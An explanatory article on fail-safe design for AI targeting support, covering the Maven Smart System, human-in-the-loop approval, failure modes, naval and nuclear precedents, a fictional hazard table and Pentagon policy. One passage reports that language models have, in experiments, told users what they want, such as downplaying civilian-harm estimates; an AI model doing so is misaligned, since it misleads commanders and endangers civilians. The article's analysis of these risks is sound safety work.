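# Fail-safe design of AI decision support for human-in-the-loop military targeting

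## AI decision support in targeting and the meaning of fail-safe

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to detect, classify, rank or recommend, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance and planning, and increasingly for targeting, which means choosing what to attack and with what. The software may pick out a vehicle in drone video, put a building on a list of possible targets, or propose an aircraft to strike it. An officer then approves or refuses. Fail-safe design, an older idea from engineering, means building a machine so that it enters the least harmful state when it breaks. This is harder to do for decision-support software than for a brake, because faulty software can keep producing recommendations that look sound.

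Militaries have had computerized decision support since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early systems ran on decision trees. A rule-based program gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can trace why. Machine-learning systems instead derive their rules from examples. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned, explains that such a system classifies an object as a missile based on how closely it resembles the objects labeled as missiles in its training data. The system's output is a probability, such as 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank, and nobody can list in advance all the cases in which it will be wrong.

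### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform and the best documented one. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to sort through drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map display that combines satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and mark them on screen with a yellow box. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users query the data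 in plain English.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Every US combatant command already had it by March (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). In a memo that month, obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable funding. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Many Maven users don't work on targeting, since the system also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

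The American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, put Maven under heavy load. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or roughly one every four minutes. The total does not show how much Maven contributed to any single strike.

### The targeting cycle

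The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target, through identification and approval, to the strike and the assessment of its effects. US targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the cycle into six phases, though staffs often work on several at once.

The commander begins by setting objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying a target. AI contributes little here, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, think militaries probably still aspire to use it at this level more than they actually do.

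AI matters much more in the second phase, target development. Intelligence staff study how the enemy's forces fit together and build a list of candidate targets, along with a no-strike list of places such as schools. Maven proposes candidates by cross-referencing classified databases with open sources, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude adds. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. According to Defense One, Claude made no targeting recommendations directly and served as an interface that helped the other modules work together. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon required its vendors to remove Claude, so the next model's role may differ.

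In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapons would have the intended effect. Each option also needs an estimate of the harm to civilians and their property. Maven ranks the available strike assets, and users can compare them on time to strike, distance and fuel. In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or amends the draft target list and assigns forces to it.

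In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out the missions. The situation may have changed since the commander approved the list, so doctrine calls for particular attention to three checks. Positive identification establishes what the object is from observation or sensor evidence. Combat identification, which must come before any attack, characterizes the object accurately enough to support a decision to engage it. Target validation confirms that the object still meets the commander's guidance, that a strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no other restriction applies. A Maven user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result on live video. The last phase is combat assessment. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so a wrong assessment in one cycle becomes a wrong input to the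 next.

All this describes deliberate targeting, in which there is time to include the target in a plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* reserves the term dynamic targeting for targets identified too late to be included. Crews and staffs then follow a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can do most of these steps alone, with much less coordination and quicker approval, which leaves the least time for human review.

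Stanley has said that before Maven, people moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, but Defense One interprets the Iran war as a case in which targets moved through the process faster than people could validate them. The exercise result can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns efficiency and CSIS gives no error rate for either cell. It does suggest how many people have left the process. Each handover between the old systems took time but also gave someone a chance to notice a mistake.

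### In the loop and on the loop

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the main difference between such a weapon and a decision-support system is how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

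With a human in the loop, a person must approve before the system's output leads to force, whereas with a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. Some hardware can operate either way, depending on its settings. The American Patriot air defense system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages the selected target on its own.

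The two arrangements differ most sharply when the person does nothing. If the operator is distracted, dead or out of contact, the strike goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop. Requiring human approval therefore protects well against the absence of a person, but much less against a person who is present and misled, and most of the worry about decision support concerns this second case. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", meaning that the officer chooses among options that the software has already selected and ordered.

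### False positives and misses

A system that sorts objects into threats and non-threats can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The object is a threat | The object is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The system raises an alert | Correct detection | False positive (false alarm): a farm truck flagged as a missile launcher |
| The system raises no alert | Miss (false negative): a launcher that passes as a farm truck | Correct rejection |

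How often each error occurs depends partly on the detection threshold, the strength of evidence at which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold turns some misses into detections, but also some correct rejections into false alarms. The base rate, the share of observed objects that are threats, also matters. When it is low, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct alerts.

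The reviewer sees only the top row of the table, because the system displays only alerts. A careful reviewer can therefore reject a false positive, but has no chance to correct a miss unless somebody is also looking at the raw video or another source.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and the safe state

The safe state of a system is the condition it should enter when it fails because that condition does the least harm. A fail-safe system enters its safe state when it fails. For a train, the safe state is at rest, and air brakes are designed to bring it there. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and the pressure in it keeps the brakes off. If the pipe bursts or two cars separate, the pressure drops and a valve on each car applies the brakes with air from the car's own tank, so the train stops even if nobody notices the fault.

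The brake works as a fail-safe only if two assumptions hold. The first is that stopping is the least harmful outcome. It usually is, though a train on fire in a tunnel may be safer if it continues to open air. The second is that the designers provided for the failure. A burst pipe lowers the pressure and stops the train, but a driver misreading a signal doesn't change the pressure, so the brake doesn't engage.

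Some machines cannot be made safe by shutting them down. An airliner cannot stop in midair, so it carries spare flight-control computers that take over when one fails. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a failure, perhaps at a reduced level.

The military use of "fail safe" goes back to American nuclear bombers in the 1950s. In the 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the U.S. Air Force's chief complained to the other chiefs that early warning was marginal, decisions took too long and nobody had the authority to launch the alert force. Bombers that waited for certainty might never leave the ground, so the "Fail Safe" concept allowed them to take off on a warning, with the assurance that they "would not continue to the target unless specifically instructed to do so." Officers briefed crews before launch to turn for home at a given point on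 the route if they had not received the "go" word. *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a Time article from the period, adds that a crew with a coded order to proceed still had to check it with base, run cross-checks against a decoy message and receive a second, confirming order. Commanders could recall the aircraft until bomb release.

The bombers turned back if they received no order to attack for whatever reason, including a false alarm, a broken radio or a destroyed headquarters. The drawback was that they would also have turned back if jamming had blocked a genuine order. In return, the Air Force could launch them early on weak evidence, because takeoff no longer committed anyone to an attack.

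A targeting system with a human in the loop has the same structure on paper, since no strike happens without approval. The weak point is the quality of that approval. Bomber crews had to confirm the go order through several separate checks, but an officer who approves a recommendation in Maven may be looking at the same data that produced it. In that case, the approval does not provide independent confirmation.

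### How these systems fail

Four kinds of failure account for most of the concern in the literature.

- Stale data: the record was once correct and the world has since changed. The preliminary US inquiry into the strike on a girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, points to an error of this kind.
- Distribution shift: the conditions a model now meets differ from those its developers built it for. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learned to favor decisions in line with existing doctrine and then faces an enemy who uses irregular tactics.
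- Deception by an adversary: an opponent can corrupt the training data, feed false signals to the sensors, or simply change behavior so that the learned patterns stop holding. The ICRC stresses that in war, unlike in peacetime, designers must always expect this.
- Overreliance by users: people accept the output without checking it enough, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Time pressure makes it worse. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through of an AI-supported strike, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a man's risk score, cannot read the dialect of his messages, and confirms the score with part of the file unread.

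Rosen and Anderson-Samways add the less familiar possibility that a language model will give users the answers they want, for instance by downplaying an estimate of civilian harm that would complicate the mission. Researchers have seen this type of behavior in experiments, but it is not publicly known whether it has affected a real operation.

Errors also accumulate along the cycle. If each of six steps were right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others and with no corrections in between, all six would be right only about 74 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, since the real figures are not public and the steps are not independent, but it shows why a good score for one component is weak evidence of how well the whole cycle performs.

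These failures produce no automatic signal like the pressure drop that applies a train's brakes when a brake pipe bursts. The map still loads, the yellow boxes still appear, and the confidence scores may stay high. A safeguard that triggers only when the software stops working would miss all of these failures, so the designers have to build in another trigger, such as an automatic hold on any target whose record nobody has checked against recent imagery.

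## Choosing the safe state at each stage of targeting

An automatic hold on a doubtful target protects the people at the target but not the people whom that target is about to attack. Designers must therefore specify which loss a system should avoid before they call it fail-safe, and the answer differs between stages of the targeting cycle.

For a planned strike on a building, the safe state is usually to hold fire. The building will probably still be there tomorrow, so a mistaken hold only delays the strike, while a mistaken strike cannot be undone. For a ship under missile attack, holding fire can kill the crew within minutes. The US Navy made both errors, wrongly holding fire and wrongly firing, within fourteen months in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war.

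### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

On the evening of May 17, 1987, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters when an Iraqi Mirage fighter flew south over the Gulf. This account of the next eleven minutes comes from Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, released in redacted form (U.S. Navy, 2018). The ship's radar picked up the jet at 8:58 p.m. The officer in charge of the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs combat, assumed the jet would fly past, and his team prepared to collect data for a routine report. At 9:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked permission to send it a standard radio warning, but the officer told him to wait. At 9:05 the jet turned toward the ship, and nobody in the room noticed.

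The pilot launched one Exocet missile at 9:07 and another at 9:08. By then the officer had seen the turn. He sent for the captain, ordered radio challenges and let a sailor go on deck to arm the chaff launchers, which throw up a cloud of metal strips to confuse a missile's radar. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second less than a minute later. Thirty-seven sailors died. The Stark had not fired a weapon or used a countermeasure, and its close-in gun, built to shoot down missiles, was still on standby.

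The rules of engagement didn't require this restraint. They included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* explains the restraint by what the crew expected. Iraq was practically an ally, its aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months, and American commanders worried about the embarrassment of shooting one down. One operator had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because he found it went off too easily. In practice, the crew assumed by default that an Iraqi jet was harmless.

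After the attack, the Navy revised the rules to emphasize that captains did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The cruiser USS Vincennes was operating under those rules on July 3, 1988, when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Vincennes, already in a gun battle with Iranian boats, detected the airliner at once, 47 nautical miles away. Two minutes later the crew began radio warnings and got no answer. Three minutes after detection, an operator picked up a momentary transponder code, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and word spread that the contact was an F-14. A minute later the crew told the ship's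 headquarters that they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away.

The captain waited when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Then a member of his team began reporting that it was descending toward the ship, although the consoles showed it climbing. The captain fired two missiles about seven minutes after the aircraft took off. They hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned airway, and killed about 290 people.

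The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the flight accurately, so much of the later discussion has concerned how people misread its data. The default label matters at least as much. The ship initially labeled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile." Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that even without the F-14 report the label would have stayed, and the captain would have had to treat the aircraft the same way. Crowe also doubted that the false reports of descent were decisive, while General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought they might have been. If Crowe was right, saving the airliner would have required a different default or positive proof that the aircraft was civilian, and correcting the crew's mistakes would not have been enough.

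It is less clear what that default should have been. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute, and Iran had air-to-surface missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, so an attacker could have launched about six minutes after it was first detected. The captain learned of the aircraft only about four minutes before he fired. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within two miles, which would have given him about two more minutes. But the ship's own missiles could not be used against a target that was too close, and Crowe judged that the captain was nearly at that point. Holding fire would have saved 290 people that day, but a standing rule to hold fire on every unidentified aircraft would sooner or later have led to another attack like the one on the Stark.

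Reversible preparation is a better default for a doubtful contact than either firing or doing nothing. Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS Coontz. At 39 miles the crew asked it to identify itself. While they waited, they turned the ship broadside to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. These steps shortened the time the Coontz would have needed to defend itself, and none of them could hurt anyone. The jet never turned toward the ship, but one encounter proves little, since the pilot may never have meant to attack.

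Warning an aircraft doesn't remove the final choice of whether to fire. The Vincennes sent nine radio warnings, four of them on the international distress frequency, and pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft. It got no reply, and the captain still had to make that choice.

### The always/never problem

Nuclear planners have worked on the same conflict for decades. A nuclear weapon must always work when ordered and never without an order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan thinks it asks military commands to do the impossible. The two demands conflict because many measures that make a weapon easier to fire on a valid order also make it easier to fire without one. In an essay on nuclear command, Arceneaux gives the example of delegating launch authority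 to lower-level commanders early in a crisis, which makes the weapons more likely to be used when nobody at the top intended it.

Engineers reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which requirement to relax, and when. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a U.S. Department of Defense handbook, defines reliability as the probability that a weapon will perform as designed, while safety concerns how things fail. A weapon must meet both standards in normal conditions, but in abnormal conditions, such as a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike, it no longer has to work and must only not detonate. Before the arming signals arrive, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident.

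Two kinds of component make this possible. A stronglink is a switch that blocks electrical energy from the parts needed for detonation and lets it through only after receiving a particular pattern of pulses. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, designed the first ones in the 1960s, according to Sandia Lab News (2013). One of the patterns signals human intent, and the weapon cannot store it, so a person has to enter it. A weaklink is a part the weapon needs to detonate but that fails early under stress. In a fire, the weaklink fails before the stronglink does, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the stronglink stops blocking energy.

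Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, recounts that early nuclear weapon safety rested on untested beliefs, such as the belief that a short circuit would turn a weapon into a dud. In fact, some short circuits led to more dangerous faults. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. A falling bomb is exposed to much the same conditions whether the crew dropped it or the aircraft broke up, so its sensors cannot establish that anyone meant to use it. The engineers therefore added a separate signal for intent.

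Targeting software can borrow that signal by requiring a person to enter a strike approval for each target, which the system cannot store, reuse or fill in. The weaklink is harder to copy. A bomb in a burning aircraft is safest when it is inoperable, because nobody nearby needs it to work. A missile-warning system, by contrast, is needed most in abnormal conditions, when an enemy is jamming the radar or the ship has already taken damage. If it shut down whenever its inputs looked strange, the enemy could switch it off by distorting them.

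### The hazard table

A standard way to find the right default is to examine how each part of a system can fail and what would happen if it did. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis, and Donnell lists it among the methods behind nuclear weapon safety. For targeting, the table used for this analysis also needs a column for time and one for the default.

Designers should choose safe states at the start of a project. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, cites research on aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affected safety were made at the concept stage. The future operators should take part because they know how they will really use the equipment. A commander with the authority to accept risk should also take part, because the choice of default determines who bears the harm when the system is wrong, and a software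 engineer lacks the authority to decide that alone.

Suppose a brigade defends a port with a fictional system called Lantern. Lantern warns of incoming aircraft and missiles, nominates targets for planned strikes, checks for civilians near each target, and sends strikes to an officer for approval. Each function can fail in two directions, so each has two rows in the table. The times are illustrative.

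| Function | How it fails | Who is harmed | How fast | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat warning | No alarm for a real missile | The brigade and people in the port | Seconds to minutes | Keep warning from a second sensor and tell the crew that the main one has failed |
| Threat warning | An airliner appears as an attacker | Passengers and crew | Minutes | Sound the alarm, challenge the aircraft and prepare defenses, but keep weapons locked until a person decides |
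| Target nomination | A clinic appears as a command post | Patients and staff | Hours to days | Leave it off the strike list until an analyst confirms it from a recent, separate source |
| Target nomination | A real launcher never appears | People whom the launcher later attacks | Hours to days | Analysts keep searching the raw imagery |
| Civilian-presence check | Civilians are there, but the check reports none | Those civilians | Minutes after approval | Treat missing or old data as "unknown," and hold |
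| Civilian-presence check | The check reports civilians at an empty site | Troops who need the strike | Minutes to days | Hold and look again |
| Strike approval | An approval goes through for a target that has changed | Whoever is now at the site | Minutes | Cancel the approval when the target record changes or a time limit passes |
| Strike approval | A valid approval never reaches the unit | Troops who need the strike | Minutes to hours | No strike through Lantern; the officer uses a separate voice channel |

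Holding fire is the default in most of the table, but it can't be the default for the whole system, because the threat-warning rows need opposite defaults for the alarm and the weapon. The alarm should be fail-operational, so that the crew still gets warnings if one sensor is lost. The weapon should stay locked, because an alarm by itself is weak evidence. A design that treats "warn and shoot" as a single function has to risk either failing to respond to a real attack, as the Stark did, or shooting down an airliner, as the Vincennes did. Separating the two functions lets the crew hear about a doubtful contact early and use the remaining minutes to identify it. The amount of evidence needed to trigger the alarm should be calculated separately, based on the harm from a false alarm and from a missed threat.

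A warning function can also fail without looking broken. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. *Machine Failing* recounts that specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. The absence of a warning on Lantern's screen should therefore never look like an all-clear. The screen could show the time since the system last detected a test signal, and raise an alarm when that time grows too long.

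The civilian-presence check needs to be able to return "present," "absent" or "unknown." If the drone feed is down, a simple query may return an empty list, which a poorly designed interface will display as "no civilians detected." The officer then sees the same message as after an hour of clear video showing no civilians. In Lantern, missing data produces "unknown," which blocks the strike just as "present" does. This also fits the legal rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

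Holding a strike can be dangerous, even when the strike was planned. A mobile missile launcher may drive away while analysts confirm it, then fire on the port the next morning. Troops under attack may be waiting for the strike that Lantern has just blocked. In such cases a commander may reasonably accept a shorter check, and the table should then have an extra row with its own default. A named person should accept the risk before the operation. If nobody does, the programmer will in effect have made the decision by choosing what the system does with an empty field.

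The time column shows where the default decides the outcome because people have no time to correct it. This happens, for example, when a missile will arrive in two minutes and identifying it takes three. The default only gives people time to do their work when a strike is six hours away and the civilian-presence check takes ten minutes. The rows with too little time for correction deserve the most debate and rehearsal.

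Defaults can also carry over from one function to another. A warning system can prudently assume that an unknown aircraft may be hostile, since the only consequence is an alarm. If the same label passes into target nomination, it becomes a reason to kill someone. On the Vincennes, "assumed hostile" was first a way to handle missing information but became part of the case for firing. Lantern should remove such labels before contacts reach the nomination function, so that a contact that caused an alarm enters it as unidentified.

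### Safe fail at the Naval Postgraduate School

Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, has led work on this problem for AI that supports weapons decisions. For *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) spent a year reviewing literature, consulting experts and analyzing air and missile defense scenarios for the Navy. They sort safety measures into four groups. Inherently safe design makes the model robust, for example by removing variables that have no causal link to the outcome. Safety reserves add margin, mainly through better and more thoroughly checked training data. Procedural safeguards include audits and training during use. The fourth group is "safe fail," which they define as keeping the system safe when it fails in its intended operation.

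Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, says operators must be able to override the system and do the task by hand. The software should also monitor itself, which Johnson calls metacognition. When it detects signs such as high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation or a failed component, it should alert the operators and revert to manual mode. Johnson groups explainability with these safeguards, presumably because people can't intervene usefully if they don't understand what the system has done.

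Robust design and better data are meant to make failures rarer, while safe fail is meant to make each failure less harmful. Suppose that Lantern nominates 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. If better training data halves the error rate, 25 wrong targets reach an officer. If the model is unchanged but the system recognizes 40 of the 50 as doubtful and holds them, 10 reach the officer. Doing both might leave 5, though probably more, since the errors that survive better training may be the ones to which the model assigns the highest confidence. However, the system will also hold some correct nominations.

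Making fewer errors overall sometimes conflicts with avoiding the most dangerous ones. Johnson reports a student's simulations of a ship using a laser against a swarm of drones, in which several algorithms predicted whether a given tactic would win. For the tactic of shooting the closest drone first, one algorithm was right in 27 of 35 runs and another in 30. All eight of the first algorithm's errors were false pessimism, meaning that it predicted a loss but the ship won. In two of the second algorithm's five errors, it predicted a win but the ship lost. With so few runs, this difference could be chance. If it held up in more runs, a captain who cared most about not losing the ship should prefer the less accurate algorithm.

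The safe-fail idea works only if the software detects that it is failing, and a model that misclassifies a clinic as a command post may do so with high confidence. The Naval Postgraduate School material lists what such self-monitoring should detect but gives no measurements of how often it would succeed, so the figure of 40 out of 50 above is only an assumption.

The other difficulty is the manual mode. When target nomination goes manual, analysts build the list more slowly, which is usually a safe state. When threat warning goes manual, a tired crew may have two minutes to do by eye and radio what the software did in seconds. Johnson and colleagues themselves write that when time is very short, engagement decisions may have to be more automated. If the AI fails during a missile attack, their advice therefore supports both manual control and more automation. A better fallback for threat warning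 is a simpler automatic alarm with fixed rules and its own sensor. The crew would lose the AI's classification of the threat but still get the warning.

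## What law and policy require of the design

The law of armed conflict already settles some of the defaults in the hazard table for Lantern, the fictional port-defense system. Three rules of that law bear directly on targeting software, and all three appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual contains a version of each rule.

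### Doubt, verification and cancellation

When there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's manual denied that any such presumption existed. It now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

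A classifier whose only outputs are "combatant" and "civilian" cannot follow this rule, because it has no way to express doubt. If it puts the probability that a man is a combatant at 51 percent, it returns "combatant." The design needs a third output, "undetermined," and has to protect everyone in that group as civilians. The law does not specify a numerical threshold for doubt, so somebody has to set one.

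In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, as the law and security journal Just Security recounts. Loading containers into a car is consistent with both preparing a bomb and delivering water. Software that scores only how well behavior fits an attack would count the jugs as evidence against the aid worker. Such software also has to account for how often harmless people load containers into cars.

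The presumption restricts only attacks, so Lantern may still sound an alarm about an unidentified aircraft, track it and challenge it by radio.

The second rule requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. The duty falls on people, so a high confidence score cannot fulfil it, though the score may be part of the evidence. In Lantern, every nomination therefore starts as "unverified." Only a named analyst can change that, by recording the confirming source and its date. If no analyst does so, the target stays off the strike list.

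"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and a crew under missile attack can do less than a staff planning next week's strikes. Software design also affects what is feasible. If recent imagery of the site is one click away, an officer who never looked at it has a weaker excuse than one who would have had to call another headquarters to get it.

The third rule requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An approval must therefore stay revocable, and somebody has to keep watching the target after the officer approves the strike. Suppose a missile takes 40 minutes to arrive and can be diverted during the first 35. If a drone films a school bus arriving at the site in the twentieth minute, there is still time to divert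 the missile, but nobody will do so if the video goes only to an analyst who has moved on to the next target. Lantern has to report the change to the person who holds the abort control.

A lost video link is a harder case. The law does not require cancellation for that reason alone, since nothing new has become apparent. The commander should decide before launch whether to continue the strike if the link fails, and Lantern should at least show that nobody is observing the target any longer.

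### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's most detailed design rules for automated weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The directive requires the armed services to design these weapons to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. It defines failure broadly, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions and coding errors. Under this definition, a weapon can fail even when its electronics work perfectly, for example because an enemy decoy fooled it.

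The failures that matter most are unintended engagements, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive calls for reducing this risk to an acceptable level while the force still meets its objectives. It expressly does not call for "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." The Pentagon has therefore rejected holding fire as a universal safe state, since holding fire can also be dangerous, as the attack on the Stark showed.

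The nearest thing to a fail-safe clause requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing. For example, a munition circling over a battlefield might have 30 minutes to find a particular group of tanks within a box ten kilometers wide. If the time runs out, it must end the engagement or request operator input. If jamming has cut the radio link, it can only end the engagement. The 1950s bombers that turned back unless they received a "go" word worked the same way.

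Operators also need clear procedures to activate and deactivate "system functions," along with transparent feedback on the system's status. The plural "functions" supports giving each function its own switch. Lantern's crew should be able to switch off target nomination while threat warning keeps running.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify, among other things, that someone is monitoring for changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the way people use the system. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from the reviews, as are some operator-supervised defensive weapons. Both kinds must still follow the design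 rules.

### Why the directive stops short of decision support

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." Maven only gives a recommendation to a person, who sends an order to a unit that has the weapons.

The directive does cover some software that recommends targets, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue potential targets to the operator or prioritize selected ones. The design rules could therefore apply to a recognition model in a tank's fire-control computer but not to the same model on a planner's screen, even if both uses lead to the same strike. This boundary is open to some argument, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts "related equipment" as part of a weapon system, and a lawyer might say that this includes a platform through which staff order strikes. But the members of Congress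 who want to extend the directive evidently don't think it covers planning software now.

The case for the exclusion is that a person already decides whether a recommendation leads to the use of force. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon maintained that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The first claim goes further than the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons that need nobody in the loop once activated. The claim about responsibility is sound, but establishing who answers for a wrong strike does not help the operator notice beforehand that the recommendation is wrong.

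Designers can apply the directive's rules to software that it doesn't cover. In Lantern, each nomination of a vehicle could carry a six-hour time limit and a 200-meter boundary around the place where the sensor detected it. If the time ran out or the vehicle left the area, Lantern would withdraw the nomination or return it to an analyst. This is the directive's rule on ending an engagement or asking for input, applied to a recommendation. Buildings don't move, so nominations of buildings need a limit on the age of the evidence instead.

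### The "governable" principle and its counterparts

Decision support does fall under a broader and vaguer set of rules, the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for its AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to AI in general and therefore to Maven. Under the governable principle, whose wording Directive 3000.09 repeats, a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and its users have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior."

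Allied and international texts contain similar language.

| Text | What it covers | What it asks for when a system misbehaves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Principles of Responsible Use (2021) | AI in defense generally | Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating the system | Commitment by member states |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Military AI generally | Safeguards against failure, with much the same two abilities as examples | Not legally binding; more than 50 states have endorsed it |
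| JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) | AI across the British Ministry of Defence | None of its five principles is called "governable"; the closest, reliability, asks for systems that are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure | Internal ministry direction |

The governable principle is easiest to apply to a system that visibly malfunctions. If Lantern starts to nominate every truck in the port, the crew can see the problem and switch nomination off. But when the software retrieves an outdated record and displays it correctly, it is working as its developers intended, and nobody has a reason to switch it off. Designers therefore have to define "unintended behavior" by its result, so that the term includes a well-formed recommendation to strike the wrong building.

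The principle also leaves open what happens after deactivation, which matters most for threat warning. "Able to deactivate" becomes a fail-safe requirement only once the designers have added a fallback way of working to take over.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI capabilities. Officials said these projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The auditors surveyed projects that included systems for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage.

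### The 2026 presidential memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary until September 3 to issue it and required annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new requirements may never be public.

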